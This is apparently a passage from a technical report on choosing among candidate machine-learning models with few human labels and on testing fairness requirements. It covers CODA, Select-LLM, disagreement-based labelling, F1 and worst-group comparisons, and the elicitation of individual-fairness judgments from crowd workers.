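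Vote entropy counts every model equally, including models that earlier answers have almost ruled out. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called CODA, which instead estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about which model is best.

CODA describes each model by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each class the model might output. The row for cows gives the probabilities that the model labels a cow "cow", "camel" and so on. Dawid and Skene used the same kind of table in 1979 to combine the judgments of several doctors. CODA starts with an estimate of each model's table and improves the estimates with each new label.

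1. It adds up the models' predicted probabilities for each input and treats the class with the highest total as a provisional label. Comparing a model's outputs with these consensus labels gives a first estimate of its table. CODA blends this estimate with a default in which the model is right half the time on every class.
2. The tables are uncertain, so each model has a range of possible accuracies. From these ranges CODA calculates the probability that model $k$ is the most accurate:

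$$P_{\text{best}}(k) = \int_0^1 f_k(a) \prod_{l \neq k} F_l(a)\, da$$

Here $f_k(a)$ is the probability density of model $k$'s accuracy at $a$, and $F_l(a)$ is the probability that model $l$'s accuracy is at most $a$.

3. For every unlabelled input, it tries out each possible label $c$ and calculates what $P_{\text{best}}$ would become. The expected information gain is the average fall in entropy:

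$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(P_{\text{best}}) - \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\, H(P^{c}_{\text{best}})$$

The weight $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the current estimate of the probability that $c$ is the true label.

4. A person labels the input with the highest gain. In each model's table, CODA adds a small amount to the cell for that true class and the model's output, then goes back to step 2.

For example, if two models are equally likely to be best, the entropy is 0.69. If either answer to a question would shift the probabilities to 80% and 20%, in one direction or the other, the entropy would fall to 0.50, a gain of 0.19. A question that only separates two models with almost no chance of being best has a gain near zero, even if they disagree strongly. The tables also make each label more informative, since a mistake on one camel lowers the model's estimated accuracy on all camels.

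Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text classification tasks with more than 3,500 trained models in total. In over half of cases, it found a model within 1% accuracy of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and in over 80% with fewer than 100. They also measured regret, the accuracy gap between the currently chosen model and the best candidate, and added it up over the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest total on 18 of the 26 tasks.

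The starting estimate explains much of this. The table shows regret in percentage points on six tasks, including several where CODA did badly.

| Task | CODA, no labels | CODA, 50 labels | CODA, 100 labels | Random labelling, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, with models adapted from paintings | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | 11.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
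| Objects in clip art, with models adapted from sketches | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Objects in clip art, with models adapted from photographs | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 5.0 | 0.4 | 56.0 | 2.9 |

On the first task, the model chosen by consensus was nearly the best one before anyone labelled anything. On the two clip-art tasks, the initial choice was worse, and 50 correct labels did not improve it. An earlier method, ModelSelector, which starts by treating all candidates as equally likely to be best, had a regret of 0.0 and 0.2 on these two tasks after 50 labels. A misleading consensus is the most likely explanation. CODA also makes deliberately small updates, adding 0.01 to a cell where the standard rule would add 1, which may have made a bad start harder to correct.

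The most alarming result was on CoLA, where CODA had a nearly optimal model after 50 labels but one that was 56 points worse after 100, although all the labels were correct. Around the seventieth label, it had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same label. Kay and colleagues trace this to CODA's estimate of how common each class is, which was more balanced than the real data. The same problem affected CivilComments, where the model with the highest overall accuracy was right on 98% of the larger class and only 54% of the smaller one. Whether a developer should want that model depends on the stated specification, but CODA selects only for accuracy. CODA still came first on a very unbalanced set of wildlife photographs, so imbalance did not always cause trouble.

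The consensus may be a poor starting point for this kind of selection. Kay and colleagues used public models and models from standard training methods, which often share much correct knowledge. If seven of eight candidates respond to the background, the consensus label for a desert cow is "camel", and the one model that responds to the animal is initially rated as less accurate. CODA may also undervalue asking about that image, because it gives the answer "cow" a low probability when calculating the expected gain. A developer who suspects a shared spurious feature would probably do better to start with equal probabilities. In the paper's tests, however, removing the consensus considerably increased regret in the early rounds, so equal probabilities are a worse start when the consensus is sound.

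The formula for choosing questions may matter less than the rest of the method. Kay and colleagues also tested a version that kept CODA's tables but asked about the inputs with the most uncertain average prediction, instead of those with the highest expected information gain. The results were also good, and sometimes better.

### Models that write text

Two language models can summarise an article in different words and both be right, so counting votes doesn't work for free text. Select-LLM, which Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, introduce, compares the outputs with a similarity score $s$ instead, such as the share of wording two texts have in common. It asks a person for a reference answer to the query $q$ with the lowest value of

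$$\sum_j \sum_k P(f_j)\, P(f_k)\, s\big(f_j(q), f_k(q)\big)$$

where $P(f_j)$ is the current probability that model $f_j$ is the best. With three models at 50%, 40% and 10%, the similarity between the first two has a weight of 0.4 and the other pairs have weights of 0.1 and 0.08. A query on which the two leaders give very different answers will therefore usually come first. If all the probabilities are equal, as they are at the start, this rule is essentially the total distance that DivDis uses.

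The rule approximates expected information gain. Calculating that gain exactly would require considering every reference answer a person might write, which is impossible for open-ended text, so Durmazkeser and colleagues use the differences between the models' own answers instead. Once the person supplies a reference $r$, Select-LLM multiplies each model's probability by $e^{s(r, f_j(q))/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much one answer can shift the probabilities, and Select-LLM sets it without human answers.

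The evaluation covered 23 datasets and 156 models, using stored outputs from public leaderboards. Select-LLM needed fewer reference answers than the strongest competing method on every dataset, from 14.9% fewer (translation from Russian) to 81.8% fewer (news summaries). On six datasets, a simpler rule that picks the queries with the least agreement was ahead for at most the first 16% of the labelling budget.

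These percentages describe how soon Select-LLM finds the best model, but a developer with a small budget also needs to know how much worse its choice can be before then. Durmazkeser and colleagues measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Select-LLM had enough labels to find the best model 70% of the time, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model in the worst 5% of runs, compared with 2.4% for random labelling with the same budget. When it had enough labels to find the best model 80% of the time, its figure fell to 2.2%. Across all the datasets and stages they checked, Select-LLM had the smallest such loss in 64 of 92 comparisons, so the early results on GSM8K are not typical. But a developer who stops very early could do worse than with randomly chosen questions.

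The method also assumes that each query has a reliable reference answer. Durmazkeser and colleagues did not test it on people's preferences between outputs, where there may be no single right answer.

### Using one model's uncertainty

Training several models may be unnecessary if one model's uncertainty is enough to identify useful questions. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a single model on a small labelled set, then labelled the inputs for which the model's most likely answer had the lowest probability. They added these examples to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process.

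| Task | Reduction in labels needed to match random labelling |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5 times fewer |
| Animal species in wildlife photographs | 1.8 times fewer |
| Whether a person is in a photograph, where buildings usually accompany people | 1.6 times fewer |
| Star ratings of product reviews | 1.3 times fewer |

On Waterbirds, the procedure picked images of birds on the wrong background much more often than random selection would have. It did the same with images of people beside trees in the third task, although the data had no labels for trees or buildings. These images distinguish the intended rule from the misleading one, and Tamkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to them.

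These benefits depended on pretraining. With networks that started from random weights, choosing uncertain inputs gave no benefit or did harm across a range of training settings. Pretraining on a smaller image collection wasn't enough for the wildlife photographs, where choosing uncertain inputs worked no better than choosing random ones. Tamkin and colleagues found that attributes such as the background are much easier to separate in the representations of pretrained networks, which may be why these networks are uncertain about the right images.

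A single model can also be confidently wrong. If it has learned to use only the background, it may label a desert cow "camel" with 99% confidence, and this procedure would then make that image one of the last to ask about. A second model that relies on the animal would label the image differently, and that disagreement would flag it right away. The training data in these experiments contained exceptions to the misleading pattern (about 5% on Waterbirds), so the experiments don't show how well one model's uncertainty works when the correlation is complete, which is the case DivDis was designed for.

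### Constructing the question

If the pool has no photographs of cows on sand, the developer can sometimes make one, for instance by replacing the grass with sand in a photograph of a cow, and ask people which animal it shows.

Khanzadeh and colleagues describe a systematic way to do this for causal models, called Interventional Separation Selection. Each possible question $q$ changes some features of an observed case and has a cost $c(q)$, which rises with the number of features changed. For two models $P$ and $P'$ that explain the original case equally well, the method looks for the cheapest change on which their predictions $A_P(q)$ and $A_{P'}(q)$ differ:

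$$k(P,P') = \min \{\, c(q) : A_P(q) \neq A_{P'}(q) \,\}$$

The method changes an example just enough to make at least two of the remaining models disagree, observes the true outcome, discards the models that predicted something else, and repeats. A small change keeps the example close to a real one, which should also make it easier for a person to judge. But it may not divide the models evenly, so a developer who pays for each answer might prefer a larger change that rules out half of them.

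The paper's main experiment used no human answers. The researchers wanted to know what trained networks respond to in pictures of three coloured digits, so they took the network's output on each edited picture as the true outcome. They needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture. People could label the edited pictures instead, but some of the pictures might look too strange to label with confidence.

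Finding the smallest separating change can be slow. Even deciding whether one exists below a given size is NP-complete for quite simple causal models, so no known method is fast in every case. If the developer limits how many features can change at once, checking every possibility takes a reasonable time.

With this procedure, the developer also knows when to stop, which a fixed labelling budget does not provide. It ends when no change below a chosen cost separates the remaining models. If the right model was among the candidates, every remaining model is guaranteed to give the right answer to every question below that cost. If it was not, the guarantee fails, possibly with no outward sign. Khanzadeh and colleagues produced this failure with networks that bypassed a component that all the candidate explanations relied on. Twenty extra edits chosen at random exposed 69% of the false guarantees,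 so random questions are useful here too.

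## Can labels on disputed examples show which model meets a fairness or robustness requirement?

Labels on disputed examples are enough to show which of two models is more accurate on a pool, but often not which has the smaller gap between groups or does better in its worst group, because those scores also depend on examples where the models agree. A developer with a requirement on either score usually has to label some undisputed examples too.

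### Why agreed examples cancel from an accuracy comparison

Suppose models A and B label a pool of $n$ inputs, and $y_i$ is the correct label of input $x_i$. The difference between their accuracies is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[B(x_i)=y_i]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. When A and B give an input the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so the term for that input is zero whatever the correct label is. Only the disputed inputs affect the total.

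For example, suppose A and B disagree on 60 photographs out of 1,000, and A is right on 40 of those and B on the other 20. A is then 2 percentage points more accurate over the full 1,000, and labels on the other 940 photographs cannot change that difference. With more than two candidates, labels on inputs where they all agree cannot change the differences in accuracy between them.

The argument only works if a mistake on an input the models agree on counts equally against both. Several widely used scores don't meet this condition.

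### Two scores that disputed labels do not settle

One is F1, which developers often use when the positive class is rare, as in malware detection. It combines the number of true positives a model finds with the number of inputs it labels positive:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives found}}{\text{actual positives} + \text{predicted positives}}$$

*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models A and B label ten items. They agree on seven, labeling three positive and four negative. A labels the remaining three positive and B labels them negative, and only one of the three is actually positive. Suppose the developer knows this and also knows that exactly four of the ten items are positive. The other three positives must then be among the seven agreed items, but which model has the higher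 F1 score depends on which of those seven are positive.

| Where the other three positives are | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the items both models label negative | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the items both models label positive | 0.80 | 0.86 |

B is more accurate by one item in both cases. The F1 ranking changes because A labels six items positive and B labels three, so their scores have different denominators. Each true positive that both models find adds 2/10 to A's score and 2/7 to B's. If the models label the same number of items positive, the denominators are equal and the disputed labels also determine the F1 ranking.

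Fernández-Barrios and colleagues measured how often this matters by comparing 3,200 pairs of existing models on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting network attacks. Each comparison used 500 items, and the models disagreed on about 55 on average. In the data reserved for the main analysis, labels on all the disputed items guaranteed a choice within 0.01 of the better F1 score for 79% of pairs. For the other 21%, either model could still have been ahead by 0.01 or more. Knowing the exact number of positives reduced that share to about 11%.

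A developer can fix this by labelling fairly few of the items the models agree on. Guaranteeing a choice within 0.01 of the best model took about 75 labels in total with the most efficient ordering, compared with 121 for finding the exact winner and 500 for labelling everything. The guarantee assumes that every label is correct and applies only to the 500 items, so it doesn't show which model will do better on new data.

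The problem is more severe when a classifier handles only its most confident cases and passes the rest to a person. Two classifiers can give every case the same label, which leaves no disputed labels to ask about, and still differ in usefulness because one is more confident about its mistakes. Suppose A and B label the same two X-rays "healthy", but A is more confident about the first and B about the second. If only the first patient is ill, B is the better model. The reverse is true if only the second is ill.

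*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studies this with AUGRC, a score that counts a mistake more heavily when the classifier is more confident about it. The paper reports 108 comparisons of four or eight candidates each, across nine datasets. At least two candidates disagreed on about 21% of the inputs. Labels on those inputs were enough to determine which candidate was most accurate in all 108 comparisons, as the cancellation argument guarantees, but were not enough to determine which had the best AUGRC in any of them.

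Finding the candidate with the best AUGRC took far more labels than the F1 comparisons did. Even someone who knew all the labels in advance would have needed to reveal 56% to 57% of them on average to prove which candidate was best. The best practical method needed about 80%, or about 70% if the developer accepted a score within 0.005 of the best. These figures are high partly because Kuboyama requires the choice to hold whatever the unread labels turn out to be. A developer who accepts a small risk of error could probably use far fewer labels by estimating the scores from a random sample.

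### Fairness and robustness requirements

Neither paper covers requirements about groups of people. The examples below extend the same reasoning to three stated specifications and do not come from the literature.

Demographic parity is the easiest requirement to check, because a developer can compare the candidate models' approval rates in each group without labels. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), the measure is common in practice and in legal frameworks where nobody has reliable labels.

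Labels on disputed examples can favour a model that is further from demographic parity. If 50% of one group and 30% of another really qualify for a loan, a model that is always right approves the two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart. Choosing the candidate that best matches correct answers may therefore widen the gap in approval rates, so the developer should check demographic parity first and then use labels to choose among the candidates that pass.

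For the equal-opportunity gap, suppose A correctly identifies 80% of the actual positives in group 1 and B 60%. The two models agree on everyone in group 0, so they correctly identify the same share $r$ of actual positives there.

| Share $r$ in group 0 | Gap for A | Gap for B | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 30 points | A |
| 50% | 30 points | 10 points | B |

All the disputed examples are in group 1, and $r$ depends only on undisputed ones. Labels on the disputed examples show that A recognises more of the true positives in group 1, but not whether that brings the group closer to group 0 or moves it further ahead. If an earlier audit had shown that group 1 was behind under both models, these labels would be enough to choose A.

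The second row also shows a weakness of the requirement. B has the smaller gap even though it recognises fewer true positives in group 1 and no more in group 0. Most developers would presumably prefer A, so it makes sense to combine a limit on the gap with a minimum true-positive rate in every group.

Labels on disputed examples can also fail to show which model has higher worst-group accuracy. For example, suppose there are two groups of ten people each, and models A and B disagree on only three people. A is right about two people in group 1, and B is right about one person in group 0.

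| Agreed examples that both get right | A: groups 1 and 0 | B: groups 1 and 0 | Better worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in group 1, 5 in group 0 | 10 and 5 | 8 and 6 | B, with 6 against 5 |
| 4 in group 1, 9 in group 0 | 6 and 9 | 4 and 10 | A, with 6 against 4 |

A gets one more answer right overall in both rows. But the better model for this requirement is the one that helps the group doing worse, and the disputed examples do not show which group that is.

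Disputed labels settle the comparison when one model is at least as accurate as the other in every group. The labels can show this because the cancellation argument applies within each group, and that model's worst-group accuracy then cannot be lower than the other's. In the cow and camel photographs, for example, the animal classifier is more accurate than the background classifier on cows on sand and camels on grass, and the two tie on the other photographs. A single spurious feature is therefore one of the more favourable cases for the method. The difficulty arises when each model is more accurate for a different group.

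Labels on disputed examples can show only which model is better. If the requirement is at least 80% accuracy in every group, the better model may still fail it, and checking this requires labels on undisputed examples.

### How firms search for fairer models in practice

Much of the work on choosing fair models from a candidate set is a response to US discrimination law. If a lender's model approves one group less often, the lender can argue that the model serves a legitimate business need, but it may still be liable if someone presents a less discriminatory alternative that serves the need equally well. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proposes counting a model as such an alternative if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

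Firms can look for a less discriminatory model without asking people for labels, because the selection-rate gap doesn't require any and they can measure accuracy on past records. The simplest search is to retrain the model many times. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, did this with three standard methods on public income, employment and mortgage data. The selection-rate gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average.

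A firm cannot know in advance when it will reach that point, so Hays and colleagues provide a stopping rule. After $t$ models, with $t$ at least 2, the probability that the next one will have a smaller measured gap than the best so far is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

The bound holds throughout the search with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Multiplying it by the smallest gap so far limits the expected improvement from training one more model. With 60 models and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is about 11%. If the smallest gap so far is 5 percentage points, one more model should reduce it by less than 0.6 points on average. The firm stops when this limit is too small to justify training another model. Hays and colleagues trained on only 3,000 examples at a time, and they expect retraining to produce less variation with the larger datasets that lenders use.

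Random retraining can miss the fairest models. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), picking the fairest of 40 random models within two percentage points of the lowest possible error reduced the selection-rate gap by 46% in one case, but the results were mixed overall. Searching directly for the fairest model under the same error limit found much fairer models. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a search of this kind that minimises a chosen gap while keeping the model's loss within a limit.

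They used it to audit COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Their candidates were simple models that used age and number of prior offences and had a loss within 1% of COMPAS's.

| Difference in average predicted risk, black minus white defendants | Lowest among candidates | Highest among candidates | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
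| Defendants who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Defendants who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

Every candidate had smaller differences than COMPAS, so COMPAS's accuracy did not require such large differences. However, every candidate still had a difference both among defendants who reoffended and among those who did not. If a specification required either difference to be zero, no set of labels could have identified a suitable model among these candidates.

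Coston and colleagues also show that measuring fairness on a selected part of the population can be misleading. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Using 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, the researchers simulated which applicants received loans and which defaulted, so they knew everyone's outcome. When they evaluated models only on applicants who received loans, the fairness gaps looked smaller than they were for every method. Human labelling would not fix this in a real bank, because nobody can tell from an application whether the person would have repaid. The approach in this report suits tasks where people can recognise the right answer, such as naming the animal in a photograph.

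*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) adds that fairness scores alone are not enough to choose a lending model, because they don't account for discrimination already present in the data. The same objection applies to audits based on historical labels, and the developer has to consider it when writing the specification.

### Disputed examples for selection, a random sample for the audit

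Most fairness and robustness requirements also depend on examples where the models agree, so the developer should collect two sets of labels. Labels on disputed examples narrow down the candidates. Labels on a random sample from each group then show how well the chosen model performs in that group, and so whether it meets the requirement.

Scores on disputed examples can't replace scores on the random sample. In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, A was right on 40 of the 60 disputed ones, or 67%. With that same score, A's overall accuracy is 96% if both models are right on 920 of the 940 agreed photographs, and 54% if they are right on only 500. Selection rules that favour the strongest disagreements make the scores even less representative, because the labelled photographs are then not a random sample of the disputed ones.

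A candidate's accuracy in a group combines the two kinds of example:

$$\text{accuracy} = w \times \text{accuracy on disputed examples} + (1-w) \times \text{accuracy on agreed examples}$$

where $w$ is the share of the group's examples that are disputed. The developer can calculate $w$ without labels. The accuracy on agreed examples is the same for every candidate, so one random sample of them in each group serves for comparing all the candidates. This is useful when each candidate is better for a different group, as in the worst-group example. The labelled disputed examples must also be a random sample of the disputed ones in that group, or include all of them.

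A model tends to look better than it is on any labels used to choose it. Laufer and colleagues retrained a model up to 100 times on income data and kept the version with the smallest selection-rate gap on a separate evaluation set. Trying more models reduced the gap on new test data on average, without making the predictions less useful. But the more models they compared, the less often the one they chose had the smallest gap on the test data. The final audit therefore needs a random sample that wasn't used to choose the model.

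The audit will often require more labels than the selection. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group. With 100 random labels, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Only people whose true label is positive count toward the equal-opportunity gap. If they make up a fifth of the group, 100 random labels include about 20 of them, and the margin for a true-positive rate of 80% is about 18 points. Reducing it to 8 points takes about 500 labels per group. The margin for the gap between two such groups is still about 11 points, so even with 1,000 labels, an auditor could not reliably distinguish a 10-point gap from no gap.

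## How can people's judgments make a fairness requirement precise enough to test?

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people get similar treatment. To test it, someone must decide which people count as similar. Correct labels don't show this, and several research groups have tried to derive it from people's answers about particular cases.

### Why individual fairness needs a similarity judgment

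Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as an inequality that must hold for every two people $x$ and $y$:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $M(x)$ gives the probability of each outcome for person $x$, and $d(x,y)$ measures how different people $x$ and $y$ are for the task, from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can be the difference between the two approval probabilities. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and a bank approves one with 70% probability, it must approve the other with a probability between 60% and 80%.

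The inequality excludes no classifiers until someone supplies the distances. If every distance were 1, all classifiers would pass, and if every distance were 0, only classifiers that treat everyone identically would. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the distances is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose distances that are public and open to revision. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that choosing them may require sociologists, legal scholars and specialists in the field. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of job applicants with different degrees, for whom it is hard to decide who is closer to whom and by how much. It concludes that the approach doesn't suit areas without a trustworthy distance.

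Asking people for the distance between every pair of cases is impractical, since 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. But people don't need to supply numbers if the classifier gives each case a definite label. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) prove in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* that a list of pairs that must get the same label can then replace any distance measure. Two labels are either the same or different, so the inequality requires identical labels for pairs below some distance and places no requirement on other pairs.

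These yes-or-no answers can unintentionally force one label on very different cases. If A must get the same label as B, and B the same as C, then A must get the same label as C, even if people consider A and C quite different. Over a long chain of cases, small differences could add up to a large one.

### Generating pairs and asking about them

Dorner and colleagues built a list of pairs of online comments for classifiers that detect toxicity. The standard way to make a pair is to swap a word associated with one demographic group for a word associated with another, but this can produce pairs that a classifier should not have to treat alike. For example, "I don't like this movie. It is so old" is harmless, but replacing "old" with "gay" makes it an insult.

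The researchers started from a public collection of about two million comments and changed the group mentioned in a comment in three ways:

- They replaced words using long lists of terms for each group.
- They trained a classifier to detect which groups a comment mentions, masked the words it relied on most, and had a second model fill the gaps with a reference to another group.
- They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite comments about another group, or to correct errors left by word replacement.

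With all three methods, they also used the classifier to discard rewrites that failed to change the group. The final pool had 100,000 pairs, including 15,000 produced with the help of GPT-3.

US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then judged some of the pairs. The main question was whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment but not the other. Workers could answer that both comments needed the same treatment, that different treatment was acceptable, or that deleting one would require deleting the other but not the reverse (with a separate option for each direction). Pilot runs had attracted bots and people who misunderstood the task, so workers first had to answer nine of ten obvious cases correctly.

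In a first study, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs. Depending on how the researchers had made the pairs, 83% to 86% of individual answers called for equal treatment, and a majority of the nine workers called for it on 94% to 98% of pairs. Word replacement did slightly better than the other methods, although it sometimes produced nonsense, such as changing "white house" to "black house".

### Predicting the answers people would give

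Labelling the whole pool would have cost too much, so Dorner and colleagues trained a similarity model, based on the language model BERT, to predict the answers. They chose the first batch of pairs at random, then chose pairs whose predictions were least certain, as Tamkin and colleagues did. Six rounds of 1,000 questions, with one worker per pair, produced 5,490 usable labels. Workers earned $0.83 for 11 questions, so the pay for 6,000 answers was roughly $450.

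A single worker's answer was often unreliable on difficult pairs. The researchers took 500 uncertain pairs that both the worker and the model had labeled as requiring equal treatment, and asked two more workers about each. The majority of the three workers rejected equal treatment for 47% of the pairs.

Five workers judged each of the 500 randomly chosen pairs in the test set. They predicted what the average American would think instead of giving their own opinion. Workers chose equal treatment in 70.9% of the individual answers, and a majority chose it for 78.8% of the pairs.

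The similarity model learned only part of this. After the extra labelling, its accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 78.8% for assuming that every pair needs equal treatment. It recognised only 28.6% of the pairs that did not need equal treatment. A more aggressive threshold raised this to 46.6%, but the model then wrongly excluded about 13% of the pairs that did.

### What the pairs changed in the classifier

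To apply the requirement, Dorner and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers with an additional penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{(s,s')} \lVert l(s) - l(s') \rVert_2$$

Here $l(s)$ is the classifier's raw toxicity score for a comment $s$, before conversion to a probability, and the sum covers the pairs of comments $(s,s')$ that should get equal treatment. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 5, so a pair with raw scores of 2.0 and 0.5 adds 7.5 to the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the lower score or lowering the higher one, while the ordinary training loss keeps the classifier accurate on the labelled comments.

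The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments) and the share of test pairs given the same label. The share covers only pairs for which a majority of workers wanted equal treatment.

| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Test pairs given the same label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Word replacement, 50 terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
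| Word replacement, longer lists | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| All generated pairs | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Generated pairs kept by the similarity model | 85.9% | 97.4% |

The ordinary classifier failed on about 71 of the roughly 394 test pairs that needed equal treatment, and the classifier trained on all generated pairs failed on about 14. Filtering the generated pairs with the similarity model reduced this to about 10, which Dorner and colleagues don't consider a clear improvement. Most generated pairs were already suitable, so there was little to filter out. When the researchers added 10,000 pairs that matched a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one, filtering raised balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%, although the 71.1% figure varied widely between runs. Without these added pairs, the human answers were therefore more useful for testing the classifier than for training it.

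Measured fairness also depends on the choice of test pairs. In another comparison, a classifier trained on replacements of the 50 terms gave both members of a pair the same label for 98.3% of new pairs made that way, but for only 86.3% of pairs made by the masking method. A developer who tested only with simple replacements would have overestimated the classifier's fairness.

A list of judged pairs can also be used to choose among existing models, because counting how many pairs each model treats alike requires no further labels. But retraining without the penalty probably wouldn't have produced a good enough model here. The margin of error reported for the ordinary classifier suggests a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points between runs, far less than the 14-point improvement from adding the penalty.

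### Judging who should do at least as well

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, also ask people about pairs of individuals, but they keep one-way answers such as "Alice should be at least as likely to get a loan as Bob". Dorner and colleagues reduce every answer to whether a pair needs equal treatment, and so lose the direction.

Suppose people compare $|A|$ ordered pairs, and a share $w_{x,x'}$ of them think that $x'$ should do at least as well as $x$. If $h(x)$ is the probability that $x$ gets the favourable decision, the classifier has to satisfy

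$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(x,x')} w_{x,x'} \max\big(0,\; h(x) - h(x') - \gamma\big) \le \eta$$

The developer sets two tolerances. Differences up to $\gamma$ don't count, and $\eta$ limits the average excess above $\gamma$. If Bob's chance of a loan is 80%, Alice's is 50% and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the excess is 0.2. If half of the people asked wanted Alice to do at least as well as Bob, the pair adds half of that excess, 0.1, to the sum being averaged. The tolerances allow the method to work even when people's answers contradict one another, but by setting them the developer decides how much unfairness to accept.

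Training alternates between fitting a classifier and raising the penalties on the pairs it treats wrongly. The final system picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that its error is close to the lowest possible within the tolerances, and that its accuracy and fairness carry over to new people. A bank might still object to choosing each applicant's classifier at random.

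In a small study, 43 participants answered questions about defendants in the COMPAS data. People differed widely in what they considered fair and in how much their requirements conflicted with accurate prediction. A small fraction of the constraints caused most of the conflict, so a developer could discuss those few with the participants.

The answers don't establish which decision is right, and a classifier that refuses everyone satisfies all of them. Jung and colleagues intend this, because they consider fairness a matter of equal treatment and leave accuracy to the learning algorithm. They mention the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police at a 1960s protest had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, since they were hitting everyone else too. When choosing among equally accurate models, this is less of a danger, because a classifier that refuses everyone would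 rarely be accurate enough to be a candidate.

### Choosing between classifiers

People can also compare whole classifiers, an approach often called metric elicitation. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers showed people two models' decisions next to the true outcomes and asked which model they preferred. The researchers then looked for the fairness measure that best explained the choices.

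The same idea can reveal how someone weighs two kinds of error. Suppose a person gives a weight $t$ to each missed case and $1-t$ to each false alarm. Classifier A misses 20 cases and raises 10 false alarms, while B misses 10 and raises 30. B is better if $10t > 20(1-t)$, so choosing B shows that $t$ is above 2/3, and choosing A shows that it is below. If each new pair of classifiers splits the remaining range in half, seven consistent answers determine $t$ to within 0.01.

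This method needs few answers, but it requires classifiers with suitable trade-offs and assumes that the formula includes everything the person cares about. If someone objects to a lender using car ownership, a formula that only weighs misses and false alarms can't represent that objection. Taka and colleagues also caution that developers must choose the models carefully.

### Predicting an auditor's verdict

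An auditor could instead look at one decision at a time and call it fair or unfair. Telukunta and Nadendla (2022), in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*, assume that the auditor forms a private judgment $f(x)$ and compares it with the system's output $g(x)$. The verdict is "unfair" when the two differ by at least $\epsilon$:

$$d(g(x), f(x)) \ge \epsilon$$

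If the auditor gives similar defendants risk scores that differ by at most 1, and the system's scores are always within 1 of the auditor's, then the system's scores for similar defendants differ by at most 3. In general, if the auditor's judgments for similar people differ by at most $\delta$, and the system's always differ from the auditor's by less than $\epsilon$, then the system's judgments for similar people differ by less than $2\epsilon + \delta$.

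The same reasoning applies to an unfair auditor. If the auditor's scores for two similar defendants differ by 5 points, a system that stays within 1 point of the auditor must score them at least 3 points apart. The auditor can therefore judge a system "fair" every time because it shares the auditor's bias.

The paper's human data come from an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid and contain no judgments about fairness. In that experiment, 400 crowd workers each read 50 descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. A simple statistical model could reproduce the predictions of 249 workers with more than 80% accuracy. But no worker always gave similar defendants the same prediction, and the paper reports that most workers met none of three group requirements, for either gender or race. The group result is weaker than it looks because, with only 50 defendants per worker, a 10-point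 gap between groups can easily arise by chance.

### What lay feedback did to a loan model

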